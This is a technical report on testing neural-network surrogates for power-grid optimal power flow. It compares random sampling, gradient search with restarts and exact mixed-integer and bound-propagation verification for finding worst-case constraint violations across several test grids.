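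Random sampling easily gets close to the worst violation in the previous section's two-demand network, where the violation depends only on total demand. About 12 of 10,000 samples have a violation above 0.17, and the true maximum is 0.18. If the network instead has 199 demands and $s$ is twice their average, the formula and the true maximum stay the same. But the violation exceeds the 0.02 of the flat part only when total demand is above 84% of its maximum. The chance that any of 10,000 samples gets there is below 1%, so the tester would almost certainly report 0.02. A search that maximises demand minus generation still reaches the corner from any start where total demand is above 80% of its maximum, which is about half of the samples.

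The training data usually share this blind spot, which makes it especially awkward. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *PGLearn*, plot total demand for a 1,354-bus grid and find a very narrow range when the loads vary independently. They conclude that a model trained on such data can only be expected to perform well within that range. If the test inputs come from the same distribution, the network looks accurate where it had training examples, but its behaviour at 95% of peak load remains untested.

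### Latin hypercube sampling does not solve this

Both DC-OPF studies with exact verification drew their inputs by Latin hypercube sampling. To draw $n$ inputs, this method divides the range of each demand into $n$ equal slices and places exactly one sample in each slice. It then randomly shuffles each demand's values separately and combines them into inputs. The samples therefore cover each demand's range evenly. If a violation depended on a single demand, one sample would be certain to fall in the worst slice.

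The shuffles are independent, however, so a high value of one demand is no more likely to coincide with a high value of another than in ordinary sampling. Each sample point is uniformly distributed over the box. A region with a fraction $q$ of the volume therefore receives $nq$ points on average under either method, and the chance that at least one point lands there is at most $nq$. With 10,000 samples, the chance of finding a total above 90% is still less than $10^{-31}$.

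Doerr, Doerr and Gnewuch (2017), in *Probabilistic Lower Bounds for the Discrepancy of Latin Hypercube Samples*, reach a similar conclusion for a standard measure of evenness. The measure is the largest gap between a box's share of the points and its share of the volume, taken over all smaller boxes that share the lower corner of the full one. With two or more inputs and at least 1,600 samples per input, this gap is the same for Latin hypercube and ordinary random samples up to a constant factor.

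*DeepOPF* (2019), which trained on independent uniform loads, acknowledges in a footnote that with many loads this may yield too few good samples near the boundary. Whether it does depends on what "boundary" means. With 199 demands, 98% of random inputs have at least one demand within 1% of either end of its range. But random sampling almost never produces an input with most demands near the ends of their ranges in the combination that worsens the violation of a particular constraint.

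### Three ways to draw demand

Klamkin and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how to generate demand patterns for OPF. Three designs are common.

In the first, each load varies independently, as in the studies of Venzke and Nellikkath. According to Baù and colleagues, most papers do this, usually keeping each load within 10% or 20% of its nominal value.

The second multiplies all loads by a common factor and adds some noise to each. For the 300-bus grid, Klamkin and colleagues draw the common factor between 60% and 100% and multiply each load by its own random number between 0.8 and 1.2. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* uses the common factor and the smaller individual deviations described in the previous section. *gridfm-datakit-v1* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2025) takes the common factor from recorded load profiles. *Bucketized Active Sampling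 for Learning ACOPF* (2022) describes a version with regional variation.

The third design specifies the correlation between loads directly. *Learning Optimal Solutions for Extremely Fast AC Optimal Power Flow* (2019) drew loads from a bell-shaped distribution with a covariance matrix, cut off at 70% above and below the base load. Giraud and colleagues set the correlation at 0.75 and sample more heavily from the lower part of the 60–100% range.

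The table applies these designs to 199 equal demands, with all figures given as percentages of nominal demand. The last column gives the standard deviation of the difference in average demand between two halves of the grid, which matters for a line connecting them. The row for Giraud and colleagues assumes the same correlation between every pair of loads.

| Design | Range of each load | Mean total | Standard deviation of total | Standard deviation of difference between halves |
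|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (Venzke and colleagues) | 60–100 | 80 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Common factor, larger noise (Klamkin and colleagues) | 48–120 | 80 | 11.6 | 1.3 |
| Common factor, small noise (*Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*) | 75–125 | 100 | 11.5 | 0.4 |
| Correlation of 0.75 (Giraud and colleagues) | 60–100 | 76 | 7.3 | 0.6 |

How poor sampling looks therefore depends heavily on the sampling design. If the worst imbalance occurs when all loads are high, independent samples never come near it, while samples with a common factor routinely do. A paper that compares gradient search with independent samples will report a large advantage for the search, much of which would disappear with a different sampler. The ranking of the two sampling designs reverses for a line between two regions, where the worst case may need high demand on one side and low demand on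 the other. Correlated samples produce this pattern even less often than independent ones.

The samples and the search also may not cover the same domain. Giraud and colleagues test on correlated loads but certify over the full box, so part of the gap between their test results and their certified bounds comes from how they drew the test data. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* searches exactly the inputs its sampler can produce, which makes the comparison cleaner.

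Spreading out the total load also makes the generators' states vary more between samples. Baù and colleagues recorded whether each generator was at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. On a 2,000-bus grid with independent loads, two samples differed on average in the status of 5.6% of the generators. When they first drew the total from a wide, even range and then chose loads to match it, the figure rose to 44.5%. Sampling at several load levels partly helps. *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies* (2025) uses three bands, 55–70%, 70–85% and 85–100%, but varies each load independently within its band. With 199 equal loads, the totals would form three narrow clusters, around 62.5%, 77.5% and 92.5%, with almost nothing between them.

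### What sampling does better than a search

An operator will want to know how often the model fails as well as how badly, but a gradient search cannot measure how often. It returns an input with a large violation, and that input may belong to a pattern that occurs daily or to one that will never occur. Sampling from a realistic demand distribution estimates the frequency directly. If 50 of 10,000 samples show a violation, the frequency is about 0.5%, plus or minus 0.14 percentage points. This estimate is only as good as the distribution, and for the same network it would differ under each row of the table.

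Sampling also works where gradients are unavailable or useless, for example on a vendor's model with secret weights or a model followed by a non-differentiable repair step. It cannot get stuck, because each draw is independent of the last, whereas a gradient search that enters the flat part of the two-demand example stays there.

Chen and Zhou make a more general case for the probabilistic approach in their late-1990s work on control systems with uncertain parameters. They point out that exact worst-case problems are often computationally intractable (NP-hard), and that worst-case measures can be quite conservative because they overstate the uncertainty. They suggest it may be better to accept a small, known risk than to design for a combination of parameters that almost never occurs.

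### Is a corner of the box a realistic input?

This is the main objection to worst-case figures for OPF models, and researchers disagree about which inputs deserve attention. Klamkin and colleagues want data that resemble real operation, with loads that move together. Puech and colleagues criticise methods that sample the whole set of feasible loads, because the resulting loads may be unrealistically uncorrelated. Other groups want the data to cover every situation the grid could physically be in. Baù and colleagues acknowledge that this coverage may make the data less realistic. But public operating data are scarce, and a model trained on past patterns may be out of date when the grid changes.

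With 199 loads, the box has $2^{199}$ corners, and some are much more realistic than others. At one corner, every load is at 100%. *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies* treats nominal demand as a reasonable stand-in for the peak, and if so, this corner is the busiest hour of the year. Independent sampling misses it by about 17 percentage points of total demand, so in this case the sample is unrealistic. A corner with one region at 100% and another at 60% is less usual but conceivable, for example when a heatwave covers half the grid. At most corners, however, neighbouring towns are at opposite extremes for no reason, so a violation there is weak evidence against a model. Such a violation matters mainly if the inputs can be wrong, since data from faulty meters or an attacker need not follow any normal pattern.

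Other inputs are unsuitable because the grid has no feasible solution at those demand patterns, so any prediction would violate a constraint, however well the network was trained. Venzke and colleagues capped demand at 100% for this reason. Baù and colleagues warn that for AC-OPF much of the load space may be infeasible, increasingly so on larger grids. A tester can check whether a feasible solution exists by running an ordinary solver once on each bad input the search returns.

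A tester can also exclude unrealistic corners by restricting the domain, as in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, where no load deviates from the common factor by more than 5 points. Even in that domain, random samples stay close to the middle in most directions. For example, the average loads in the two halves of the grid can differ by up to 10 points, but across random samples this difference has a standard deviation of only 0.4. With 199 loads, a tester therefore still needs something better than random sampling to reach the remaining corners.

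## Theory: why gradient search can stop short of the worst case

The gradient describes the violation only near the current input. That would be enough to reach the maximum if the violation had a single smooth peak. But the violation of a ReLU network is made up of linear pieces that meet at sharp edges, and a search can stop at many points where the violation is far below its maximum.

### Linear regions and local maxima

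*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) defines each linear region as a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, on which the network is a linear function plus a constant. The same ReLUs are active throughout a region, so the matrices $D_k$ in the product formula for $J$ are constant there, and so is $J$. The gradient of a violation is therefore also constant within the region, unless the imbalance or the flow changes sign.

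A network with $N$ ReLUs has at most $2^N$ regions. For three hidden layers of 50 neurons, this is about $10^{45}$. Plate and colleagues also give a bound that is smaller when there are few inputs:

$$\prod_{k} \sum_{j=0}^{m_k} \binom{n_k}{j}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of ReLUs in hidden layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the smallest of the number of inputs and the widths of the earlier layers. The 9-bus grid has three demands as inputs, so each layer contributes a factor of 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876, and the bound is about $9 \times 10^{12}$. Trained networks typically stay below such bounds.

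The gradient jumps when the search crosses a border between regions, because a ReLU switches there. Let $g_i$ be the input to ReLU $i$, and let $b_i$ be the rise in the violation per unit of that ReLU's output. If the ReLU switches on, then

$$\nabla v_{\text{new}} = \nabla v_{\text{old}} + b_i \nabla g_i$$

The border is where $g_i = 0$, so $\nabla g_i$ is perpendicular to it, and only the slope across the border changes there. The surface bends upward if $b_i$ is positive and downward if it is negative. If the downward bend is strong enough, a rise toward the border becomes a fall beyond it, and the border is a ridge.

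A case with a single demand $x$ between 0 and 100 MW is enough to produce a false summit. Let the violation be

$$v(x) = x - 3\max(0, x-30) + 5\max(0, x-40)$$

The violation rises by 1 MW per MW of demand until it reaches 30 MW at $x = 30$. It then falls by 2 MW per MW to 10 MW at $x = 40$, and climbs by 3 MW per MW to 190 MW at $x = 100$. A search with short steps that starts below 40 ends near the first peak and returns about 30 MW. From any start above 40, it reaches 190 MW.

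### Why a small gradient does not signal a maximum

In this example the gradient is never small, even right next to the peak, whereas in the flat part of the two-demand example it is zero even at values far below the maximum.

For smooth functions, checking the gradient is a quick way to test whether a search has reached a stationary point. Tian and So (2025) prove in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* that no quick test exists in general for functions made of linear pieces, unless P = NP. Deciding whether a given point is a local minimum of such a function is co-NP-hard, and flipping the function's sign gives the same result for local maxima. Even testing approximately for stationarity, a weaker property than local optimality, is NP-hard.

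Checking whether a point is a local maximum is hard where many borders meet. If 20 ReLUs switch at the same point, up to $2^{20}$ regions may touch it, and the violation might rise into any of them. The check is easy at a corner of the box where no ReLU switches, because the corner is a local maximum if every entry of the gradient points out of the box. This is useful in practice, since the worst inputs that Venzke and colleagues found lay on the box's boundary.

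A tester also cannot fix in advance a number of steps that will always be enough. Tian and So cite a theorem that covers any number of steps, any choice of step sizes and any starting point. For each such combination, there is a piecewise linear function of two variables, with limited slope, on which the search has not come near a stationary point when the steps run out.

### Finding the global maximum is NP-hard

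Confirming a local maximum would not show whether a higher one exists. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to determine this by turning a puzzle into a neural network. In the puzzle, each node has one of $k$ colours, and some pairs of nodes are linked. The task is to choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are linked.

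The network has one input per colour, and each node has its own number. The output has a spike of height 1 wherever an input equals the number of a node of its colour, and a ridge of height 1 wherever two inputs add up to the total of two linked nodes' numbers. The numbers are chosen so that no two pairs have the same total. With ten colours, at most ten spikes and 45 ridges can add to the output at once, so its maximum is 55 if the puzzle has a solution and at most 54 if it has none. Subtracting 54 from the output makes the maximum 1 if there is a solution and zero or less if there isn't.

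An algorithm that always found a value at least a thousandth of the true maximum could tell these cases apart, and so would solve the puzzle. The puzzle is NP-hard, so approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any factor is NP-hard too, even with one hidden layer and a box-shaped domain. Gradient search takes a modest number of quick steps, so unless P = NP, there must be networks on which it misses almost all of the worst-case violation. The same applies to any other fast search.

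The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens with trained networks. It also applies to exact verification, yet Venzke and colleagues verified their networks exactly in minutes. The problem is also easier with few inputs. One exact method lists every linear region and solves a linear program in each, which takes time of order $n^{hd}$ for $h$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs. Froese and colleagues prove that, in general, essentially no faster method exists under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. With three hidden layers, the exponent is 9 for three demands and 597 for 199.

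### No gradient behind inactive ReLUs and clipped outputs

An inactive ReLU contributes nothing to the gradient, however close it is to switching on. The spikes in the puzzle network are an extreme case. Each consists of three ReLUs:

$$\max(0, 8(z + \tfrac18)) - \max(0, 16z) + \max(0, 8(z - \tfrac18))$$

where $z$ is the distance from the node's number. The sum rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within a width of a quarter, and is zero everywhere else. To the left of the spike all three ReLUs are inactive. To the right all three are active and their slopes cancel, so the gradient is zero there as well.

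Clipped outputs have the same effect, and they may be common in DC-OPF. A DC-OPF linear program has an optimal solution in which the number of generators running strictly between their limits is at most one plus the number of full lines. With two full lines on the 300-bus grid, that is at most three of the model's 57 generators. A network that reproduces such solutions well may clip most of its outputs, which makes most rows of $J$ zero. The remaining gradient shows only how the unclipped generators respond to demand. It does not show what happens when a clipped generator comes off its limit, even if a change of a few megawatts in demand would cause that. The models in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* have a clamping layer, which is linear in the middle and constant at both ends, so the same problem can arise there.

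### Steps that are too small or too large

In the one-demand example, a search that starts at $x = 41$ with a step size of 0.001 reaches only 42.5 MW after 500 steps. It finds a violation of 17.5 MW, while the true worst case is 190 MW.

Large steps can also make the search overshoot a narrow peak, because such a peak is steep and the search moves furthest where the surface is steepest. On the sides of a puzzle spike the gradient is 8, so with a step size of 0.05 each step covers 0.4, which is more than the width of the spike. The first step therefore lands on a flat part of the surface, wherever on the spike the search starts.

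A large step can also help by accident. With a step size of 15, a search that starts at $x = 28$ jumps over the dip to 43 and then continues to the corner. Trying several step sizes is therefore worthwhile even when one seems to work.

### Cycling

With a step size of 4, the search from $x = 28$ goes to 32, back to 24, and then to 28 again. It repeats these three inputs forever. The largest violation it stores is 28 MW, slightly below even the local peak.

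In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that such cycles are common when attacks on image classifiers use the sign of the gradient and a fixed step size. Most often the search alternates between two points on the boundary of the box. The gradient points towards a higher value outside the box, and projection brings the input back. Along the face of the box, each step overshoots the best point, in alternating directions.

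Each step depends only on the current input, so a search that returns to an earlier input can find nothing new. Doldo and colleagues store a short code for every input visited and stop at the first repeat. This check doesn't change the outcome, and it cut computation by up to 96%. A tester can use the freed computation to try another start or to continue from the best point with a shorter step. Shortening the step is not clearly the better choice. Croce and Hein credited their adaptive rule with stronger attacks, but Doldo and colleagues found that it often did no better than a fixed step and sometimes did worse.

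### The wrong constraint

A search can also reach the true maximum of its objective and still miss the worst violation, if that violation is of a different constraint. Nellikkath and colleagues give power balance, generator limits and line limits separate objectives for this reason. If there are too many lines to search them all, software can evaluate every constraint at each input the search visits and keep the largest value for each constraint. This partial safeguard takes very little computation, because every step already predicts all the generator outputs. Each value kept is a valid lower bound on the worst violation of its constraint, but for constraints the search did not target, the visited inputs are little better than arbitrary samples.

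### What multi-start adds

Restarting helps only if one of the starts leads to the worst case. If a share $p$ of all starting inputs leads there, $n$ independent starts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$.

| Share of starts that lead to the worst case | 50 starts | 200 starts | 1,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 0.13 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

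If 1% of starts lead to the worst case, 50 starts will miss it more often than they find it. About 300 are needed to cut the probability of a miss to 5%.

The formula is the same as for random sampling, but each start is more likely to succeed than a random sample, because it only has to land on the slopes that lead to the peak rather than near the peak itself. In the one-demand example, 60% of starts lead to the maximum, whereas 0.6% of inputs have a violation within 1% of it. However, a 100-step search takes about as much computation as 200 samples, which would come within 1% of the maximum with probability 0.72, so sampling is slightly better here. With many demands, gradient search usually does better, as it did in the 199-demand network of the previous section.

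Nobody knows $p$ in advance, but the runs provide some evidence about it. By the argument used earlier for sampled maxima, after 200 independent starts a tester can be 95% confident that at most 1.5% of starts lead to a larger violation than the largest one found. The tester can also divide the number of peaks that only one run reached by the total number of runs. This gives the Good–Turing estimate, a standard estimate of the chance that the next start will find a new peak. If 200 runs include 30 peaks that only one run reached, the estimate is 15%, so it's too early to stop.

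### Why the worst data points are not independent starts

None of these calculations applies to the searches by Nellikkath and colleagues, which start from the 50 worst data points. Multiplying the probabilities requires the outcomes of different starts to be independent, and they may not be, because these inputs may resemble one another. If the inputs fall into five groups, and all the searches in a group climb to the same peak, the 50 searches find at most five peaks.

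The selection also changes $p$. If high ground surrounds the worst peak, far more than 1% of the selected starts lead to it, and the method works very well. If the worst peak is narrow, the share may be zero. Suppose a broad hill reaches 100 MW and a narrow one reaches 300 MW, and 1% of the box leads to the narrow one. About 100 of 10,000 samples then lie on the narrow hill. With many demands, nearly all of these may be near its foot, where the violation is only a few megawatts. If so, the 50 selected starts all come from samples halfway up the broad hill, where the violations are larger, and every search ends at 100 MW. Choosing 50 starts at random would have given a 39% chance of finding the 300 MW peak.

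Adding the next 50 inputs from the list would do little, since they probably lie on the broad hill too. Mixing in random points, or taking only one start from each group of similar inputs, would help more. But independent starts can still miss the worst case. The searches in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* used many sampled starting points, and in one 300-bus test they still ended 12% below the true maximum.

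### Restarts around the best point

In December 2025, Tong and colleagues tested restarts that add random noise to the best input found so far. The search restarts once it has improved very little for a set number of steps, such as 100 or 1,000. The noise in each coordinate is divided by the square root of the number of coordinates, so the typical length of the jump doesn't depend on the input's dimension.

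The method clusters these starts deliberately because, if high peaks tend to lie near one another, a short jump from a good peak often leads to a better one. But it works badly if the worst case is on the other side of the box, so it is worth running from several distant starting points.

### Step sizes from the distance to the next region

The second method of Tong and colleagues adds their rule for lengthening steps that would cover too few linear regions. It estimates the distance to the nearest border with a ratio test, which linear-programming solvers use to find how far a solution can move before it hits a constraint. The software runs the network at the current input $d$ and again at $d + \nabla v$, and records the change $\Delta g_i$ in the input to each ReLU. The smallest non-negative ratio is

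$$u = \min_{i:\; -g_i/\Delta g_i \,\ge\, 0} \left( -\frac{g_i}{\Delta g_i} \right)$$

For example, if a full gradient step changes the inputs of three ReLUs from 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, the ratios are 3, 0.4 and −1.25. The negative ratio is ignored because that ReLU is moving away from its switching point. The nearest border is therefore 0.4 of a gradient step away, and $u = 0.4$. The calculation is exact for ReLUs in the first hidden layer but only an estimate in deeper layers, where earlier ReLUs may switch during the full step and change the slope.

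The distance to the border is $u\|\nabla v\|$, where $\|\nabla v\|$ is the length of the gradient. With the settings that Tong and colleagues chose, the rule for the length of the step reduces to

$$\max(\lambda\|\nabla v\|,\; u)$$

If the gradient has length 0.01 and $\lambda$ is 1, the ordinary step has length 0.01 and crosses about two and a half regions of the estimated size. The rule replaces it with a step of length 0.4, which crosses about 100. The smaller the gradient, the more regions the new step crosses, so the search keeps moving in deep networks where the gradient almost vanishes. The rule never shortens a step, and with a step size of 50,000 the search did as badly with the rule as without it.

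### The test on 36 network shapes

Tong and colleagues compared both methods with plain projected gradient ascent and with a method that solves linear programs. The networks had 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs, two, four, six or eight hidden layers, and 100, 1,000 or 10,000 neurons per layer, giving 36 shapes. For each shape, they generated 20 networks and ran every method on each network for two hours on one processor core. They had first tuned the gradient methods on five other networks of the same shape. They scored each method by how often it came within a given factor of the best result on the same network.

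Both new methods did better than plain gradient ascent overall. The advantage of perturbed restarts was smaller at 10,000 neurons per layer. Tong and colleagues suggest this is because steps take so long in these networks that plain gradient ascent has less time to get stuck. The ratio test made no difference with 10 inputs but clearly helped with 100 and 1,000.

The plain method appears to have run as a single search without restarts. If so, the comparison shows that restarting is better than staying at a local maximum for the rest of the two hours, but not that restarting near the best point is better than independent random starts. Independent starts are the obvious alternative for an OPF model, because OPF networks are far smaller than the largest networks in the test and the starts take very little time.

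### Solving a linear program in each region

The linear-programming method comes from an earlier paper by Tong and colleagues (2024). It fixes every ReLU in its state at the current input, and a solver finds the exact best input in the linear region where those states hold. The search then moves past this point by 1% of the distance just covered, to enter the next region, and repeats until a region brings no improvement. There is no step size to choose within a region, but the move across the border can skip a small region if it is too long. If it is too short, rounding error can leave the input on the border and make the search stop too early.

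Each step of this method gains more than a gradient step but takes much longer. In one hour, it completed an average of 204 local searches on networks with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, but only three with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons per layer. In the two-hour test of 2025, it was therefore the best method for the three smallest combinations of depth and width, and its results improved relative to those of the other methods as the runs got longer. The OPF networks described so far, with three layers of 50 neurons, are near the small end of this range.

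Testers can also alternate between taking gradient steps and solving a linear program in the current region, a method mentioned in the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023). Solving even one linear program at the end of a gradient search would correct a final step that overshot or fell short within the region.

### Random weights and trained weights

The 720 networks in the two-hour test were untrained, with random weights. Tong and colleagues chose them to match earlier studies, and argue that many distinct random functions are more representative than networks trained for particular tasks. This limits how well the results apply to OPF models, which are trained. Plate and colleagues note that training options change the number and size of the linear regions, and cite work in which many neighbouring regions of trained networks had nearly the same slope. Such networks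 may have fewer local maxima where a search can get stuck, so a plain search could do better than it did in the test and the remedies would add less. Clipped outputs make the search harder, because they create flat areas that the random networks did not have.

The 2024 paper includes one test on a trained network, a classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 500 neurons. For each of 50 images, the linear-programming search and the commercial solver Gurobi had an hour to find the most damaging small change to the image. The search's result was at least 1% better for 68% of the images, and Gurobi's was at least 1% better for 30%. For 10% of the images, the search found a change that made the classifier mislabel the image and Gurobi found none. So a local search can be useful on trained weights too, but this test did not include projected gradient ascent.

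## Experiments in which an exact solver checks the search

Measuring how far a gradient search falls short of the true worst case requires a method that can prove what the worst case is. This is possible for DC-OPF because nearly everything in the problem except the ReLUs is linear, and a mixed-integer program can represent a ReLU exactly.

### Encoding a ReLU with one binary variable

Suppose the input $\hat z$ of a ReLU always lies between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$. Let $z$ be the output, and let $b$ be 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. Four linear constraints then describe the ReLU:

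$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le U b, \qquad z \le \hat z - L(1-b)$$

If $b = 0$, the first and third constraints force $z = 0$, and the second allows this only when $\hat z \le 0$. If $b = 1$, the second and fourth force $z = \hat z$, and the first allows this only when $\hat z \ge 0$. Venzke and colleagues took this encoding from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). According to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), it is the most widely used encoding for ReLUs.

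The solver treats the demands, the ReLU outputs and the binaries as unknowns and looks for the combination with the largest violation. A network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons each has 150 binaries. Clipping each generator's output to its limits requires two more ReLUs per generator, which adds 114 binaries on the 300-bus grid. A 2,869-bus grid with 510 generators and layers of 100 neurons has 1,320 binaries, most of them from the clipping.

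A ReLU needs no binary if its bounds $L$ and $U$ have the same sign, because it is then always active or always inactive. Venzke and colleagues also fixed every ReLU that never changed state in their 100,000 samples, which removed 56.5% of the binaries on average. Fixing ReLUs this way weakens their proofs, because a ReLU that is inactive in every sample could still become active at a corner of the box that random samples never approach. Their worst-case figures hold only if the fixed states are correct throughout the box. During training, they set 80% of the weights to zero, which makes the program easier to solve and does not affect the proof.

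### Why loose bounds make the solver slow

The solver starts by letting every $b$ take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, which is quick to solve. But fractional values of $b$ allow ReLU outputs that the network would never produce, so the result is only an upper bound on the violation. To lower it, the solver picks one ReLU and creates two subproblems, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. It discards any subproblem whose upper bound is below a violation already found, and splits the others again. In the worst case, this procedure, called branch and bound, may have to examine every combination of ReLU states.

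The two-demand network from earlier shows how much $L$ and $U$ matter. Its one ReLU has the input $s - 1.6$, where $s$ is total demand, so the input lies between −0.4 and 0.4. The shortage is $0.5z - 0.02$. With these bounds, the relaxed problem has a maximum of 0.18, which is the true worst case, so the solver can stop without splitting anything.

Suppose the bounds are instead set to −4 and 4, which are valid but ten times too wide. At the corner (1, 1), the last two constraints become $z \le 4b$ and $z \le 0.4 + 4(1-b)$. With $b = 0.55$, both allow $z = 2.2$, although the ReLU's real output is 0.4. The upper bound on the shortage rises to 1.08, six times the true value. One split restores the true value, since the maximum is 0.18 with the ReLU active and −0.02 with it inactive. But in a network with hundreds of ReLUs, the excess in one layer feeds into the next, and the number of splits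 can grow exponentially.

*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) examines the trade-off between the tightness of bounds and the time needed to compute them. The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which combines the extreme values of each neuron's inputs. It ignores that all the neurons depend on the same demands. If two neurons both output the same demand, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −1 to 1. The bounds become looser with every layer.

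A slower method bounds each ReLU's input by minimising and maximising it with a linear program, or with the mixed-integer program itself. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* uses the quick method first, and a slower one only where tighter bounds could still help. Venzke and colleagues followed a similar sequence.

Better encodings have helped less than one might expect. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* describes an extended formulation that is stronger in theory but did not significantly speed up solving in its developers' tests. Nellikkath and colleagues added general cutting planes, which are extra constraints that remove fractional solutions. These were ineffective and sometimes slowed the solver on the larger grids.

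### How α,β-CROWN tightens the bounds

The method that did help was α,β-CROWN, the verifier mentioned earlier for its 10,000 gradient-search restarts. Its basic step, CROWN, encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line runs from 0 at $\hat z = L$ to $U$ at $\hat z = U$:

$$z \le \frac{U(\hat z - L)}{U - L}$$

The lower line passes through the origin with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. CROWN substitutes these lines for the ReLUs, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This gives a single linear function of the demands that is never smaller than the quantity it bounds. Maximising that function over a box takes no search, because each demand goes to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative.

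In the two-demand network, the upper line is $z \le 0.5(s - 1.2)$. The shortage is therefore at most $0.25(s - 1.2) - 0.02$, which has a maximum of 0.18 at $s = 2$.

The α in the tool's name refers to tuning the slopes of the lower lines by gradient steps. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop at any time and keep the best bound it has found. When the tool branches by assuming that a ReLU is active or inactive, it adds this condition to the objective with a multiplier β, which it also tunes by gradient steps. The search therefore uses gradients to change the demands and raise the lower bound, while the verifier uses them to change α and β and reduce the upper bound.

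All these steps run well on graphics processors. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) reports that its method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), all the top tools in recent verification competitions combined bound propagation with branch and bound.

Nellikkath and colleagues used α,β-CROWN only to compute the bounds $L$ and $U$, at 10 seconds per ReLU. They then passed these bounds to Gurobi, a commercial solver, which solved the mixed-integer program.

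### The experiment on four grids

The 2024 study covers grids of 300, 793, 1,354 and 2,869 buses. Each grid has one network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons, or 100 for the largest grid. The input domain is again the 60–100% box. On test data the networks look accurate, with an average prediction error below 0.5% and an average balance violation between 0.16% and 0.27% of maximum load.

The gradient search started from the 50 worst of the 10,000 sampled inputs. Gurobi then had five hours to solve the exact problem, starting from the search's result. The table gives power-balance violations as a percentage of maximum total load and line violations as a percentage of the line's capacity.

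| Constraint | Grid | Worst sampled input | Gradient search | Solver's best input | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 300 buses | 6.24 | 13.64 | 14.39 | 14.39 |
| Balance | 793 buses | 8.68 | 28.89 | 29.71 | 61.76 |
| Balance | 1,354 buses | 24.48 | 24.67 | 24.69 | 24.69 |
| Balance | 2,869 buses | 11.91 | 23.00 | 23.01 | 77.75 |
| Lines | 300 buses | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
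| Lines | 793 buses | 20.87 | 35.34 | 36.16 | 64.27 |
| Lines | 1,354 buses | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Lines | 2,869 buses | 17.02 | 41.64 | 42.45 | 123.54 |

In five of the eight rows, the search improved greatly on its starting points, finding a violation 1.7 to 3.3 times as large as the worst sampled one.

### Where the truth is known

The last two columns agree in four rows, so the true worst case is known there. The 300-bus line result does not test the quality of the search, because the worst case is zero. The zero is not a property of the grid, since Venzke and colleagues had reported worst-case line violations averaging 3,449 MW for networks with the same number of neurons on the same grid and box. The 2024 paper does not discuss the difference.

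On the 1,354-bus grid, the search reached 99.9% of the true balance violation and 99.4% of the true line violation. The samples had already reached 99.1% and 97.4%, so the search could add little. The samples' result is surprising for a grid with 674 independent loads, since random samples should stay far from most corners of the box. Perhaps the violation depends on only a few loads and rises sharply near the ends of their ranges. Latin hypercube sampling covers each load's range evenly, so it could then come close to the maximum.

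The balance violation on the 300-bus grid is therefore the only case where the true value is known and the samples fell well short of it. The worst sample reached 43% of the true value, and the search reached 95%. The remaining gap is 0.75% of maximum load, or about 176 MW. This is a good result for a quick local search, but it comes from one network on one grid.

### Where the solver only failed to improve on the search

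On the 793-bus and 2,869-bus grids, the solver ran out of time with a wide gap between its bounds. The search's balance result of 23.00% on the largest grid could be almost exactly the worst case, or less than a third of it. The worst case lies between about 30,500 and 103,000 megawatts. For the lines of the same grid, the violation the search found is between 34% and 98% of the worst case. On the 793-bus grid, the ranges are 47% to 97% for the balance and 55% to 98% for the lines.

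Nellikkath and colleagues correctly describe the search results on these two grids as close to the best solutions found, but the best solution found may be far from the worst case. The solver is also a weak check on the search. As they note, general-purpose solvers are slow to find inputs with large violations, which is why they added the gradient search. If such a solver starts from the search's result and improves it by only 0.01 percentage points in five hours, the result may be nearly optimal, or the solver may have spent the time on other parts of its search tree.

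### What tighter bounds contributed

To isolate the effect of bound tightening, Nellikkath and colleagues compared three ways to compute $L$ and $U$. The table gives the upper bound on the balance violation after five hours of solving, again as a percentage of maximum load.

| Grid | Interval arithmetic | Mixed-integer tightening | α,β-CROWN | Solver's best input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 buses | 41.33 | 31.25 | 14.39 | 14.39 |
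| 793 buses | 86.08 | 70.70 | 61.76 | 29.71 |
| 1,354 buses | 48.27 | 37.68 | 24.69 | 24.69 |
| 2,869 buses | 93.49 | 86.81 | 77.75 | 23.01 |

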